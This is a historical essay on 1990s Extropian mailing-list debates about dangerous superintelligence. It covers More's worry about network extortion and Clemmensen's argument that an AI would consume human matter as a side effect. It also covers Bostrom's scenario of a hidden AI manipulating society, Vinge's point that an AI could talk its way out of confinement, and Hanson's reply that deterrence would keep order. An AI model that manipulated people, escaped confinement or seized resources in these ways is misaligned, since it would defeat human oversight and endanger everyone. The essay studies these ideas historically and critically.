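# How warnings about dangerous superhuman AI were received among the Extropians

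## The Extropians, their principles and their email list

The Extropians were a transhumanist movement of the late 1980s and the 1990s. Transhumanists hold that people can and should use science and technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The movement formed around Max More, a British philosopher living in California; the magazine *Extropy*, first published in 1988; and the Extropy Institute, whose president was More. The movement's email list began in 1991, and members argued there about machines far more intelligent than people years before AI safety was a field of research.

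The name "Extropian" plays on "entropy". Max More defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality and several other desirable qualities, and Extropians wanted more of it. They hoped to live far longer than the human body now allows, and some arranged for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in case later medicine can revive them. They also hoped to improve their minds through drugs, computers wired to the brain and eventually life outside the brain. Most wanted very little government or none.

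In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) thought the Extropians' politics set them apart, because they combined radical optimism about technology with radical libertarianism. Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several members, disliked much of what they believed, but More's own writings support him on this point. A profile in The Observer (1995) described the movement's customs, including Extropian T-shirts, a special handshake, the greeting "Upward and Outward!" and a habit of taking hopeful new names (Max More was born Max O'Connor).

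### How the list worked

New subscribers received a long welcome message, which the list's manager, David McFadzean (1996), reposted on 4 October 1996. It described the list's interests, which included life extension, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule), space colonization and "individualist, voluntary approaches" to social institutions. Members were not to insult one another. The list enforced this rule through a private legal code, the kind of law they favored, with the list administrator as judge and an adjudicator to hear appeals.

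The list was not meant "as a forum for debating the basics", and anyone who argued for socialized medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect to be refuted and then ignored. The dangers of intelligent machines were not among the subjects closed to debate. In a passage included in the message, Hal Finney, a programmer who had joined in August 1991, wrote that Extropians were not dogmatists and that, if practical problems stood in the way of their hopes, they should discuss them now and look for solutions.

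Several participants later became well known for other things. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a tool for browsing the old messages, lists notable members including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, Nick Szabo, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the most persistent writer on the dangers of superhuman AI.

### The five principles

*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) set out what members were supposed to have in common. This version, 2.6, was dated January 1996, and More posted it to the list that July. Dynamic optimism was one of its five principles. Of the other four, Boundless Expansion meant seeking more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and room in the universe, and removing whatever limits stood in the way. Self-Transformation meant continually improving oneself morally, intellectually and physically, through reason and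 experiment. Intelligent Technology meant using science and technology to overcome "natural" limits on human life. Spontaneous Order meant preferring decentralized, voluntary arrangements, above all markets, to central control.

Max More expected people to "co-evolve with the products of our minds" and eventually merge with them. Someone who saw intelligent machines as a future part of themselves would not easily see them as rivals. More favored "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but in the same sentence he refused to stifle advancement or cringe before the unfamiliar. A member who took the principle of Spontaneous Order seriously would also distrust any plan to put a central authority in charge of dangerous machines.

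It is hard to know how many members took all this seriously. The day after More posted the principles, Hanson (26 July 1996) asked how far people on the list held More's attitudes, and guessed that they mainly shared technical understanding and a willingness to think carefully about the future. He proposed a survey to find out. The principles are better evidence of what More wanted the movement to be than of what any one member thought.

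### Dynamic optimism

More wrote the essay "Dynamic Optimism" for the magazine in 1990 and rewrote it for a wider readership in 1996. Dan Fabulich posted the full later version to the list on 13 September 1997, in reply to a newcomer who felt that she was falling behind and slowly dying.

More defined dynamic optimism there as "an active, empowering, constructive attitude" that creates the conditions for success by concentrating on possibilities and opportunities and acting on them. The definition in the first version, which survives in a Czech translation, More (1998), in *Dynamický optimismus*, is close to this but puts rationality into the definition itself: a positive, empowering and rational attitude to what individuals and groups can achieve. (More renamed the principle practical optimism in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998).)

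More distinguished dynamic optimism, which is an attitude, from a forecast. The expectation that life will get better is a factual belief, More wrote, and is either right or wrong. The optimist adds a commitment to certain ways of thinking and behaving, of which More listed twelve. Five concern how one interprets experience, such as dwelling on what is constructive, not whining, and questioning supposed limits. Seven concern how one influences events, including rationality, willingness to experiment and personal responsibility. More did not completely separate the attitude from the forecast, however, and also held that the world is such that a realist will normally be an optimist.

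More cared most about distinguishing dynamic optimism from faith. A passive optimist believes that someone or something else, such as God, the state, a spouse or extraterrestrials, will make things turn out well, and so has no reason to work for it. More's example in the first version was death. A believer deals with the fear of death by accepting a doctrine about the afterlife, whereas a dynamic optimist reads up on diet, exercise, cryonics and uploading, and tries whatever looks promising.

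People with faith and dynamic optimists also respond differently to bad news. More admitted that both focus selectively on the good, but the dogmatic optimist refuses to look at evidence that things are going wrong, while the dynamic optimist accepts it and starts thinking about what to do. Selective focus "does not mean avoiding warning signals". More saw no sharp line between the two attitudes and thought that people could slide from one into the other without noticing. As a safeguard, More recommended regularly reviewing one's own thinking and spending time with people who share one's aims but will criticize one's ideas.

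That doctrine is more demanding than its name suggests, but More also advised optimists to avoid people who discouraged them and to keep bad news to themselves unless mentioning it would help someone or lead to a solution. Two members arguing over a gloomy message could therefore each quote the essay in support.

The essay is also mostly about private life. More's evidence came largely from the psychologist Martin Seligman, who found, for example, that among newly hired insurance salesmen the optimists outsold the pessimists by 8 percent in the first year and 31 percent in the second. This is a reason to expect that optimism helps people who can fail, learn and try again, but it is very little reason to expect that optimism helps with dangers that allow only one attempt.

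### Superintelligence, singularity, uploading and seed AI

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. A chess computer does not qualify, however well it plays, because it is good at only one thing. List members usually shortened the word to "SI", and wrote ">AI" for an artificial intelligence greater than human.

The singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to humans. People can predict each other's actions partly because they are similarly intelligent, so they can't predict a much more intelligent mind in the same way. More's description in the principles was looser. He described a time when everything is so different and changes so fast that nobody can foresee life beyond it, and he attributed the expectation only to "some of us".

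Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer so that it can run and be improved there. The roboticist Hans Moravec described one way to do it in *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon measures a thin layer of the patient's brain, writes a program that behaves the same way, checks with the patient that nothing feels different, and removes the layer. It repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty and the mind is running on the computer. *Extropy* carried several articles on uploading, including Robin Hanson's "If Uploads Come First", according to the table of contents in Reboil's *Extropy*.

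A seed AI is an AI built to improve its own design repeatedly until it is superintelligent. The term is Yudkowsky's and dates from the later years of the list. Goertzel explained that the programmers write a fairly simple program of moderate intelligence that can change its own code. The program makes itself a little smarter, which makes it better at the next round of changes, and so on.

Uploading and seed AI might both lead to superintelligence, but an upload begins as a particular person, with that person's attachments, scruples and vices, while a seed AI begins with whatever goals its programmers managed to give it.

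### What members could already have read about dangerous machines

The idea that machines might eliminate humanity is much older than the list. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012) traces it to Samuel Butler, who worried in 1863 that machines would replace people as the dominant beings on the planet. An Extropian in the mid-1990s could easily find four more recent authors on the subject.

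The British statistician I. J. Good described the basic mechanism in a 1965 paper. Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that could outdo any human at all intellectual work could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. According to Muehlhauser, Good had recognized by 1970 that switching off the power might not work against a machine able to outsmart its owners, and that the thing to worry about was its motivations.

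Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about nanotechnology and mainly hopeful, but one chapter covers the dangers, including thinking machines and runaway replicators. Drexler argued that advanced AI systems, depending on their goals, might gather enough knowledge and power to displace people, and that winning such a contest would show only that they were better at winning. Max More placed the book among the ten to read first, and every new subscriber to the email list received a welcome message recommending it.

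*Mind Children* was on both lists too, and More had reviewed it in the magazine's second issue. Moravec also expected machines to overtake humanity, but he regarded them as our descendants and saw no reason to mourn their succession. In a 1993 exchange that Goertzel quoted, Moravec told the writer Mark Dery that people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket", though Goertzel acknowledged that Moravec was playing devil's advocate. Muehlhauser also credited *Mind Children* with the argument that AI may threaten our existence, but that we may have to hurry towards it anyway because we will need it against other threats.

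Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote the 1993 essay that did the most to spread the term, "The Coming Technological Singularity". He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon after, and counted physical extinction among the possible outcomes. He also argued briefly against simply locking the machine up. If you were confined to your house, with only a narrow channel of data to jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you, you could surely come up with some "helpful advice" within a few years of your time that would happen to set you free.

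Good, Drexler, Vinge and Moravec agreed on much about superhuman AI but differed over how much it worried them. Good and Drexler wanted precautions, Vinge doubted that such an AI could be kept confined, and Moravec was content for machines to replace humans.

### What survives of the list

The public archive begins in late July 1996. On 25 July More told the list that it had moved to a new server and that posts were now appearing in an archive. On 3 August More wrote that this archive had started "just a couple of weeks ago". Statements like these are a better guide than the dates in message headers, some of which are wrong. In *Extropians By Subject*, the archive's index for August 2000, the header dates run from 25 July 1996 to 7 February 2036. From its true start, the archive covers about eight years and holds some 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors. A successor list took over afterwards.

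Most posts from the list's first five years are still not public. The old list was private, and Tim Freeman (2 August 1996) explained that forwarding a post had always required its writer's permission, so that anything of value on it was "essentially lost". Hanson (8 August 1996) had kept "many megs" of old posts and suggested that one volunteer collect everybody's files and permissions, and More (23 August 1996) offered almost the whole archive to anyone willing to do the work. Members had raised the danger by about 1993. Damien Sullivan (24 December 1996) looked through a megabyte of unread mail from three years earlier and copied out some of the subjects, including "Will Jupiter Brains consider us lunch?" (a Jupiter Brain is a hypothetical computer the size of a planet). People who were not on the old list cannot read the replies, and the "first" warnings of 1996 are only the earliest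 still available.

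## The first surviving warnings, August and September 1996

A month after the start of the public archive, list members spent eleven days arguing over whether machines more intelligent than people would get rid of humanity. The thread, "Thinking about the future...", contains the earliest known posts in the archive that make the case for such a danger in any detail. Max More feared extortion by AIs in computer networks. Dan Clemmensen thought a superintelligence might destroy humanity unintentionally, and Nick Bostrom thought a malicious one could arrange humanity's destruction without being noticed.

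### How the thread began

David Musick opened the thread, and Voss (25 August 1996) quoted his main points in a reply the same day. Musick thought it only a matter of time before AI far exceeded human abilities. He saw no reason to think that people would control developments past a certain point, or that present forms of life would have much of a chance against the new ones. This did not upset him. He wrote, "Survival of the fittest. We're all for it when we're the fittest."

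So Musick was making a prediction, and he rather welcomed it. Peter Voss, who later founded an AI company, turned it into a warning. "I'll die trying!" he answered, and he called for major breakthroughs in philosophy, ethics and psychology "before AI outsmarts us totally". If people could work out what their lives are for and how they come to value things, they would have a chance of building an AI that shared their purposes. Voss also suggested developing AI first as an extension of human minds, so that people gained knowledge and creativity before the machines became too autonomous. Either way the designers had to know what they were doing, and he did not want to leave the design of AI to random or evolutionary processes. (He hastened to add that he was definitely not a statist.)

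The first quarrel in the thread was over whether it would be bad for machines to replace humanity. Stephen de Vries asked members to imagine that they had invented an algorithm crucial to humanity's successor. He asked whether, since their idea would be immortal, they wanted to live on through their genes or their ideas. More (26 August 1996) answered "NEITHER!" and said he was vastly more interested in living on himself. De Vries then wrote that he was loyal to complexity and the "life force", and would not stand in the way of a superior intelligence. Voss (27 August 1996) replied that he had to regard anyone who would sacrifice him to a life force as "extremely dangerous", and classed such sacrifice with sacrifice to God, race or country.

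Musick and de Vries largely agreed with Moravec. More and Voss objected as individualists who hoped to live forever and did not want to be replaced. The movement was fond of technology and suspicious of collective causes, but a member who put his own survival first had a very good reason to take this danger to the species seriously.

Musick's post may not be the first of its kind in the archive, which was already a month old. Members had been discussing another kind of doom that August. Robin Hanson had put an article called "The Great Filter" on the web, and Clark (19 August 1996) urged everyone to read it. Hanson inferred from the lack of any sign of intelligent life elsewhere that something must usually stop life from spreading through the universe. Bostrom asked why humanity should avoid a doom that had befallen everyone else, and Hanson (23 August 1996) replied that it depended on how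 much of the filter still lay ahead. The precaution they were discussing was extra care for ecosystems, even if it substantially reduced economic growth. Elsewhere, people had been asking for years how to control machines. *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), an article published by the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association, opened by asking how anyone could control a machine significantly more intelligent than any human being.

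The main posts came in this order:

- **25 August.** Musick opens the thread and Voss replies.
- **26 August.** Anders Sandberg doubts that people and machines will compete. More answers with his worry about extortion, and Hanson (26 August 1996) tells More that institutions matter more than values.
- **27 August.** Sandberg and an unsigned poster suggest ways to give AIs good values. Bostrom (27 August 1996) asks Hanson to explain himself.
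- **30 August.** Bostrom (30 August 1996) asks whether the police are supposed to deal with a malicious AI, and Hanson (30 August 1996) says yes. That evening Clemmensen describes humanity's destruction as a side effect.
- **31 August.** Clemmensen argues that a superintelligence with almost any goal would want more intelligence.
- **3 September.** Bostrom sets out his argument about manipulation. Hanson, Clemmensen and Eric Watt Forste all answer the same day.
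- **4 September.** Bostrom (4 September 1996) discusses how the first >AI might turn out bad, and Clemmensen sends two more posts.

### Extortion through the networks

More's warning was a reply to Sandberg, a Swedish member who expected people and their successors to settle in different niches. Sandberg (26 August 1996) pointed out that the Earth is a horrible place for a being made of dry nanomachinery, because its air oxidizes things, its gravity is hard to escape, and raw materials are much easier to gather in the asteroid belt. He suggested that such beings might evolve there and trade their products for "interesting biological experiences from Earth".

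More (26 August 1996) thought this a good point about the long run but saw a dangerous period before it. He thought superintelligences (SIs) would probably arrive before really excellent robotics. The first SIs would therefore not move around much physically, and might instead be spread across the computer networks that people use for crucial functions. They would need people to do things in the physical world, which would leave people in a strong position, but powerful SIs in the networks could still exert "massive extortionary power, if they were so inclined". More concluded that researchers should pay attention to the values and motivations they build into SIs.

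This is a modest claim for such a warning. The danger lasts only as long as people and machines share the same space, and the harm More described was coercion. An SI that depends on people has a reason to keep at least some of them alive. It could also coerce people without hating them, if it wanted something from them and did not much care what happened to those who refused. This fits More's condition that the SIs "have no regard for our interests".

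More also spoke of destruction in his reply to de Vries, sent four seconds earlier. He would encourage researchers to give an AI values that made it less likely to destroy humans, though he would much rather support systems that directly augmented human intelligence. He also suspected that the problem might be slow to arrive, because he thought the money was in specialized systems for jobs like air traffic control and drug discovery, and he saw less commercial interest in humanlike intelligence. But he thought that once the components existed, someone would put them together "just to show that it can be done".

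Sandberg (27 August 1996) agreed that an SI's values mattered but doubted that it would use extortion, because any SI could deduce that humans react irrationally to threats. This is a fair objection to open threats, but the same deduction could lead an SI to influence people in ways they would not notice. Bostrom described one such way a week later.

Several members accepted that values were important but did not agree on how to install them. Sandberg (26 August 1996) thought a flexible AI would probably change any goals its makers gave it. He later suggested bringing AIs up like children, an idea from David Brin's short stories. He thought it would be best for AI to begin as an extension of human minds, so that people entered the posthuman world as an old but indispensable part of something larger, like the brainstem in a human being. Voss (26 August 1996) liked this and thought it might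 protect people from "rogue AIs".

The most interesting proposal came in an unsigned post. *controlling AI* (27 August 1996) proposed building the motives of AIs around love of humans, much as people love their friends, children or pets. The poster did not mind being a pet, so long as it came with reasonable freedom. The post argued that a very intelligent machine might redesign itself or its descendants so as not to depend on people, but that if it loved people, it would want its descendants to love them too and would deliberately pass the motive on. Sandberg had supposed that a mind able to change its goals probably would, but the poster had noticed that a mind judges such a change by the goals it already has.

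### Destruction as a side effect

Dan Clemmensen had considered the danger before the thread began and had decided not to worry about it. He set out his views in an essay, "Paths to the Singularity", dated 20 April 1996. He later thought the essay was lost, until a member who had kept a copy reposted it to another list (Broderick (2002), in *Paths to the Singularity*).

Clemmensen expected the singularity to come from people and computers working together. The human would set goals, recognize patterns and make decisions, probably with a joystick and a microphone, while the computer presented information as a moving picture, as in video games like *Doom*. When such a partnership became modestly better at technical invention than the most intelligent human, it would start improving itself, rewriting its own software and making full use of every computer on the internet within a few hours. Then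 it would buy control of suitable companies, order new machine tools and use those to build better ones, which would take a human-level planner between a few days and three weeks.

Clemmensen called the eventual result S. Since S could do anything that the laws of physics allow, nobody could predict its actions without understanding its motives. It might decide to maximize its computing power by turning the Sun into a neutron star. Signals would take less time to cross a computer made of such dense matter, and Clemmensen estimated that it would run six to nine orders of magnitude faster.

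He acknowledged that S could end all human life and destroy the Earth, but he thought people should not worry about this, since S was inevitable and would do such things "only after due consideration, if at all". He also thought it futile to delay S to try to design a good one, because either another group would create S first or S would turn out good or bad regardless of its designers' efforts. He thought people might be able to address some smaller dangers: frightened people might shut down the networks and cause havoc, workers might stop turning up once human labor became pointless, and fanatical collaborators might make the system "do something weird" until it outgrew their ideas.

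By the end of August Clemmensen was much less reassuring. When another member asked why AIs would want to destroy people, he answered (30 August 1996) that they might not want to. An SI might not think people worth considering, and might wipe them out as a "trivial side effect" of something else it was doing. In April he had relied on S to consider the matter before acting, but now he doubted that it would.

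Clemmensen used the neutron star example again, this time adding the consequences for people. An SI decides to compute faster by adding mass and turning it into computing units. It gathers all the mass in the solar system, most of which is in the Sun. He wrote that this is "likely to be unhealthy for the humans". The SI may then compress everything into a neutron star to make the computer even faster.

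Clemmensen's first answer to why an SI would want so much computing power was that the only SI that would matter was one that wanted to become more intelligent. He argued that people who could build one SI could probably build many, with many different motives, but that this one would have a built-in feedback loop. He also thought that its creators would very likely share its motive, since otherwise they would be unlikely to create an SI.

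Clemmensen (31 August 1996) gave a more general answer the next day, while replying to Forste, who thought that an SI would do better to cooperate with human researchers. Suppose that the SI has some other goal. A more intelligent SI would achieve most such goals more easily, and therefore "increasing its intelligence is likely to be an intermediate goal". With this step the argument no longer depends on anyone's building an SI that values intelligence for its own sake. Put together from his posts of that week, it goes as follows:

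1. More intelligence helps with most goals.
2. An SI with almost any goal will therefore try to become more intelligent.
3. One way to do that is to add computing capacity, which has to be made out of something.
4. The SI can get the most capacity by using all the matter available, including the matter that people live on and depend on.
5. Unless the SI also has the goal of preserving humanity, nothing in its reasoning counts against using that matter.

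The fourth step is the weakest, because an SI may not need as much intelligence as it can get, even if more intelligence helps with most goals. A machine whose goal is to prove one theorem may already be intelligent enough, and dismantling the Sun first would only delay the proof. Clemmensen (4 September 1996) restricted his "simplest example" to an SI whose goals are best served by a maximal increase in computing capacity. He said he could think of many such goals but did not name any. The argument is much stronger for goals with no natural stopping point, such as learning everything or making as much of something as possible.

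Hanson later challenged another part of Clemmensen's scenario, the explanation of why his SI would stay in the solar system. Clemmensen had said it would think so fast that anything it gained from sending probes elsewhere would come too late to be useful. Hanson (22 September 1996) did not see why fast hardware should make a mind impatient. If Hanson was right, the SI would have less reason to stay in the solar system, but that would not make the people there any safer.

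### What Omohundro and Bostrom later added

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed a similar argument much more fully. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to improve themselves, acquire resources, protect themselves and preserve their goals, unless their designers took care to counteract these tendencies. Even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while it was off. In 2012 Bostrom made two separate claims. The first was that a few intermediate goals, including self-preservation, better thinking and more resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. The second was that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about counting grains of sand.

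Clemmensen already discussed self-improvement and the gathering of resources in 1996, though he treated resources mainly as material for more intelligence. Matter and energy are also directly useful for most goals, however intelligent the agent already is. He did not discuss self-preservation. In his April essay he doubted that people could shut the system down once it controlled more than a few computers, but he gave no reason why it would resist.

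He also lacked the idea that an agent will try to preserve its goals. Omohundro argued that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, because it will probably do less for its current goals if they change. The unsigned poster of 27 August had recognized this in the case of love. In Clemmensen's essay, by contrast, the system outgrows the ideas of its first human partners.

Clemmensen also lacked Bostrom's second claim, which Bostrom did not firmly hold in 1996, when he listed moral convergence among the ways a first >AI might turn out bad. Without a claim like it, the fifth step is poorly supported. Someone could accept the first four steps and still expect the SI to discover, as it grew more intelligent, that it ought to leave people alone, which is what Clemmensen hoped would happen.

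### One malicious machine

Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, signed his posts "Nicholas". Starting from Hanson's assurance that the police would hunt down an >AI that misbehaved, Bostrom (3 September 1996) asked readers to suppose that one was malicious. He argued that if it were only moderately more intelligent than people and sat in a laboratory, they would switch it off. If it were running a banking system, the economic losses could be great, but it would hardly threaten total destruction unless somebody had given it control of the American nuclear arsenal.

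Transhumanists, however, usually had in mind something like a machine a million times faster than a human brain, with a correspondingly large memory. Bostrom asked whether such a machine might steer a whole society through subtle suggestions that each seemed very reasonable but together gradually changed attitudes and policies. Meanwhile, the machine would appear perfectly decent and concerned for everyone's welfare.

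Whether this could work depends on societies as well as on the machine. Bostrom described society as "quasi-chaotical", meaning that small disturbances often have large consequences that nobody expects. A manipulator could therefore have a large effect through small actions, but would find it hard to control the results. To do so, the machine would need social life to contain regularities that were obvious to it but looked like irrelevant coincidence to people. Its power would depend on how much psychology and sociology remained to be discovered, and on how much of that an >AI could learn within a few years.

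A malicious >AI might not have to do much, because society might already be close to what Bostrom called a "road to disaster". A medical experiment might happen to produce a deadly virus, or a small incident might lead to escalating hatred between China and the United States. Bostrom concluded that if the world had only one full-blown >AI, and it were malicious, it could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

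Bostrom did not claim that a malicious >AI was likely, only that one could do these things if it had no rivals. His critics that day questioned both the malice and the lack of rivals. Hanson (3 September 1996) granted that people would be at the mercy of a single mean super-AI but did not expect one to be so far ahead of the rest. Forste (3 September 1996) had no doubt about the power to manipulate but could not see why an SI would keep such a motive. Neither disputed the power to manipulate, although it is the most speculative part of the argument. Nobody knew how many useful regularities an >AI could find, and Bostrom offered no estimate.

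Clemmensen (3 September 1996) thought Bostrom had been too cautious, and wrote that a superhuman AI with the goal of destroying humanity could do it "within weeks, not decades". Bostrom had described a very intelligent machine that used its intelligence on people, while Clemmensen described one that would first use its intelligence to improve itself, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

Clemmensen (4 September 1996) explained the estimate of weeks by imagining himself as part of the first superintelligence (SI). He would increase his own intelligence, take control of a large amount of money and solve the remaining engineering problems of nanotechnology. Then he would send purchase orders to machine tool makers, hire people and build the first self-copying assemblers. Within weeks, the SI would have more intelligence, more sensors and more means of acting than all of humanity.

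The weak part of this timetable is the physical work. A faster mind can design a machine tool in less time, but it still has to wait for a factory to make it and a truck to deliver it. Clemmensen also assumed that the SI could derive most of the knowledge it needed from first principles, with few experiments. If nanotechnology turned out to need long rounds of trial and error, the weeks he predicted could easily become years, though perhaps fewer than Bostrom had allowed.

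### Malice and indifference

Bostrom's argument requires a machine that wants people dead, while Clemmensen's holds for one that is indifferent to them. More's requires only that the machine want something from people and disregard their interests, though it would also hold for a hostile machine.

Clemmensen wrote that "unless the AI has the active preservation of humanity as a goal" it was likely to destroy humanity as a side effect. His argument does not require the machine to be malicious. Most designers would not give it a hatred of humanity, and it has no obvious reason to develop one, but on his argument the absence of hatred is not enough. The designers would have to give the machine the goal of preserving humanity, and that goal would have to survive any changes the machine later made to itself.

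An indifferent machine harms people only if they are in its way or made of something it can use. Clemmensen's argument therefore needed his intermediate goal and his inference that it would lead the SI to seek enormous amounts of matter. Bostrom needed neither, because a malicious machine already has a reason to harm people. The two arguments can also be combined. An indifferent SI that still depended on human factories would have good reason to keep people calm and helpful for a while, and Bostrom had described how it might do so.

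### Ten years, and a hope

Clemmensen still wanted the singularity to come quickly. On 31 August he argued that developing an SI was probably the fastest way to nanotechnology and uploading, and that the quickest way to develop one was to work on software tools and the visual presentation of information. He predicted that this would bring the singularity within ten years, or by 2006.

The forecast was wrong, which casts some doubt on his judgment of how fast such things happen. It hardly affects his argument about side effects, which concerns what an SI would do once it existed, whenever that might be. But his calm about the remedy seems rather odd given that he believed people had at most ten years to avoid being destroyed by accident, and mainly offered them a hope.

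He hoped that the SI would develop a "morality" that included preserving humanity or, better, uplifting all humans. On 3 September he said he was still trying to work out how transhumanists could further this, so he no longer held his April view that any such effort was futile. He admitted the next day that he had no utilitarian argument for it. If his own morality went into the SI, it would try to preserve the humanity of those who wished to keep it. Otherwise he hoped its intelligence and knowledge would lead it to discover "a compelling reason to be nice to humanity".

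The hope depends on intelligence changing what the SI wants, which is hard to reconcile with the warning, where greater intelligence gets the SI more of what it already wants. Both could be true if there are moral facts that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and be moved by, but Clemmensen did not argue that there are.

Musick had started the discussion cheerfully, but he was less cheerful by November. Musick (16 November 1996) asked what people could do to avoid being destroyed by their creations, and thought that restraining the machines would work only for a while. Musick (17 November 1996) saw "a great possibility" that humans as they are now would be destroyed so that more advanced forms of life could use their matter and energy, and asked for someone to convince him that his reasoning was incorrect.

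## The reply that laws, deterrence and rival AIs would keep order

Max More had asked researchers to take care over the values they built into superintelligences, because superintelligences in the computer networks might extort people. Robin Hanson (26 August 1996) replied that this attributed "too much to values and too little to social institutions". He thought that peace depends mostly on laws, armies and people's need for one another, and that the same things could restrain machines.

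### Mexico and tall people

Hanson argued that the United States is usually at peace with Mexico for reasons that have little to do with how much individual Americans value the lives of Mexicans. Similarly, he said that liking short people has little to do with why tall people, himself included, have not slaughtered them. He pointed instead to military deterrence between nations, laws that deter crime within them, and the various ways people depend on each other.

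He concluded that people have little to fear from AIs that are not slaves and are part of society, meaning that they own property and have allies among different nations and corporations. He didn't say why slavery mattered, but it may be because a slave has much less to lose. An AI with property could lose it if the courts convicted it or stopped working altogether. The alliances probably matter because they would divide the AIs between rival countries and firms, so a conflict would probably have both people and AIs on each side.

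Hanson made one exception, writing that people do have something to fear from AIs that can do their jobs better and for less. He seems to have meant only ordinary competition, but the exception is a problem for his argument, because he thought peace depended partly on mutual need.

This reply is attractive mainly because it doesn't require anyone to work out what an AI ought to value. Voss had called for breakthroughs in philosophy, ethics and psychology before AI arrived, whereas Hanson proposed relying on courts and contracts, which already exist. The reply also doesn't require putting a central authority in charge of the research, which few Extropians would have accepted.

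The comparisons are less reassuring than they appear. A tall man is only slightly stronger than a short one, and could not defeat a crowd of short men. The gap between the United States and Mexico is much larger, and the United States went to war with Mexico in 1846 and took about half of its territory. The long peace since then partly supports Hanson, because the United States found peace worthwhile even though Mexico could not have won another war. But that peace has depended mainly on what the United States wanted.

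### Hunting down the AI and its kin

In the first of two attempts to establish what Hanson meant, Bostrom (27 August 1996) guessed that Hanson thought human values were fairly constant, or varied mainly with people's surroundings, so that the framework of society largely determined how powerful agents behaved. If that was Hanson's view, Bostrom wrote, they could ask whether it would still hold in a world with >AI. Hanson replied that he meant something else, that legal and military deterrence were "robust mechanisms for preventing violence".

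Bostrom (30 August 1996) then asked whether a somewhat malicious >AI would really refrain from harming people because it was illegal. Hanson (30 August 1996) replied that it would. He said that in the worst case people would hunt the AI down and kill it, and if that threat was not enough, they might kill all its kin as well. He called this an "ancient idea".

Deterrence can work on agents with terrible values. A man who hates his neighbors may still leave them alone because he doesn't want to go to prison. But the agent has to mind the punishment, and somebody has to be able to inflict it. An AI with copies of itself hidden on a thousand computers might not much mind losing one. Carrying out Hanson's threat to kill its kin would destroy the copies if the police could find them, but the threat would deter only an AI that cares what happens to them.

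Four days later Hanson (3 September 1996) answered Bostrom's argument that a malicious machine could steer a whole society through suggestions nobody would notice. He conceded that a single mean super-AI would have everyone "at its mercy" if the rest of the world lagged far behind it. He thought this danger was not peculiar to AI, because one person in control of any vastly superior technology would be just as frightening, whether it was nanotechnology, nuclear weapons or "homemade black holes". But he thought that no AI was likely to be very far ahead of the others, "so they can police each other".

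In August Hanson had expected people to catch the criminal, but now he expected other AIs to do it. The change is sensible, since human police would have little hope of catching a mind much more intelligent than their own. But it weakens the advice Hanson had begun with, that More should not worry so much about what AIs value. If AIs do the policing, people are safe only if those AIs object to crimes against people as well as to crimes against each other.

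### Bostrom's answer of 4 September

Bostrom (4 September 1996) answered that one AI might get far ahead of the others, and that even if none did, rival AIs might be useless for keeping order.

The lead would come from self-improvement. If breakthroughs in computer technology were still to be made, an AI might set off the kind of intelligence explosion Good had described. Bostrom credited this view to Clemmensen. The AI might, for example, be the first to make efficient use of nanotechnology. If nanotechnology could do what Drexler thought it could, access to a single laboratory would be enough for the AI to win before anyone else knew there was a contest.

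Bostrom had described a slower course the day before, in which the first >AI needed years to learn how societies work. He agreed with Hanson that other >AIs would probably exist by then, because the first one's discoveries would spread and people would use them to build more. But these AIs would in effect be its offspring, and they might inherit some of its basic properties, including its values. A bad first >AI could influence the development of computers so that one set of values prevailed among its successors. They could then reach a "tacit consensus" on getting rid of "the human pest" without organizing a conspiracy.

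This is a serious problem for Hanson's threat against an AI's kin, because if the later AIs descend from the first one, the AIs expected to enforce the threat are the same kin it targets.

Bostrom then listed three ways in which the first >AI might turn out bad:

1. **Accident.** Its programmers make a mistake.
2. **Bad builders.** A bad group of people builds it for military or commercial purposes. Such a group is presumably very powerful already, and its success makes it more so. The values of that company, state or culture are therefore likely to go into later >AIs too.
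3. **Moral convergence.** Sufficiently intelligent beings might come to value the same things, possibly because values are in some sense objective, and what they all see might be that it is best to annihilate humans. "In this case we should perhaps let it happen?" Bostrom asked in parentheses.

He pointed out that policing would fail in two cases even if progress were slow and the first >AI had little influence on how the others were made. It would fail with bad builders because the same powerful people would supply the values each time, and with moral convergence because every AI would reach the same conclusion by itself. The other AIs might be sound only if the first had gone wrong by accident and they had not inherited the fault.

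How much safety rival AIs add depends on whether their values are independent. Suppose there are ten AIs, each with a one in ten chance of being hostile to people. The chance that all ten are hostile is one in ten billion if their values are independent, but one in ten if they all take their values from the same source, in which case the nine extra AIs add no safety.

Some of Bostrom's cases support a fear of extinction better than others. A military or commercial group might be ruthless, but it would hardly want an AI that killed its own members, so bad builders are a better reason to fear conquest than extinction. Moral convergence would threaten everyone only if the truth about morality were that people should die. Other Extropians took the same belief in convergence as a reason for confidence. The most troubling possibility in the post is probably a mistake that later machines copy from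 the first, since it requires neither wicked people nor a horrible moral truth.

### Would lesser minds come first?

That September, in a thread called "Darwinian Extropy", Anders Sandberg made a different argument against the idea of a sudden lead. Members seemed to him to assume that superintelligence would appear out of nowhere, as when a nanotechnology workstation at MIT transcends one night and takes over the world. He thought this very unlikely. Minds below the human level would come first, then minds at about the human level, and people would learn about the problems and risks of engineering intelligence before superintelligence arrived. A superintelligence would not be "a single giant among lilliputs", because there would also be many beings of human size, armies of dog-sized ones and trillions of Lilliputians.

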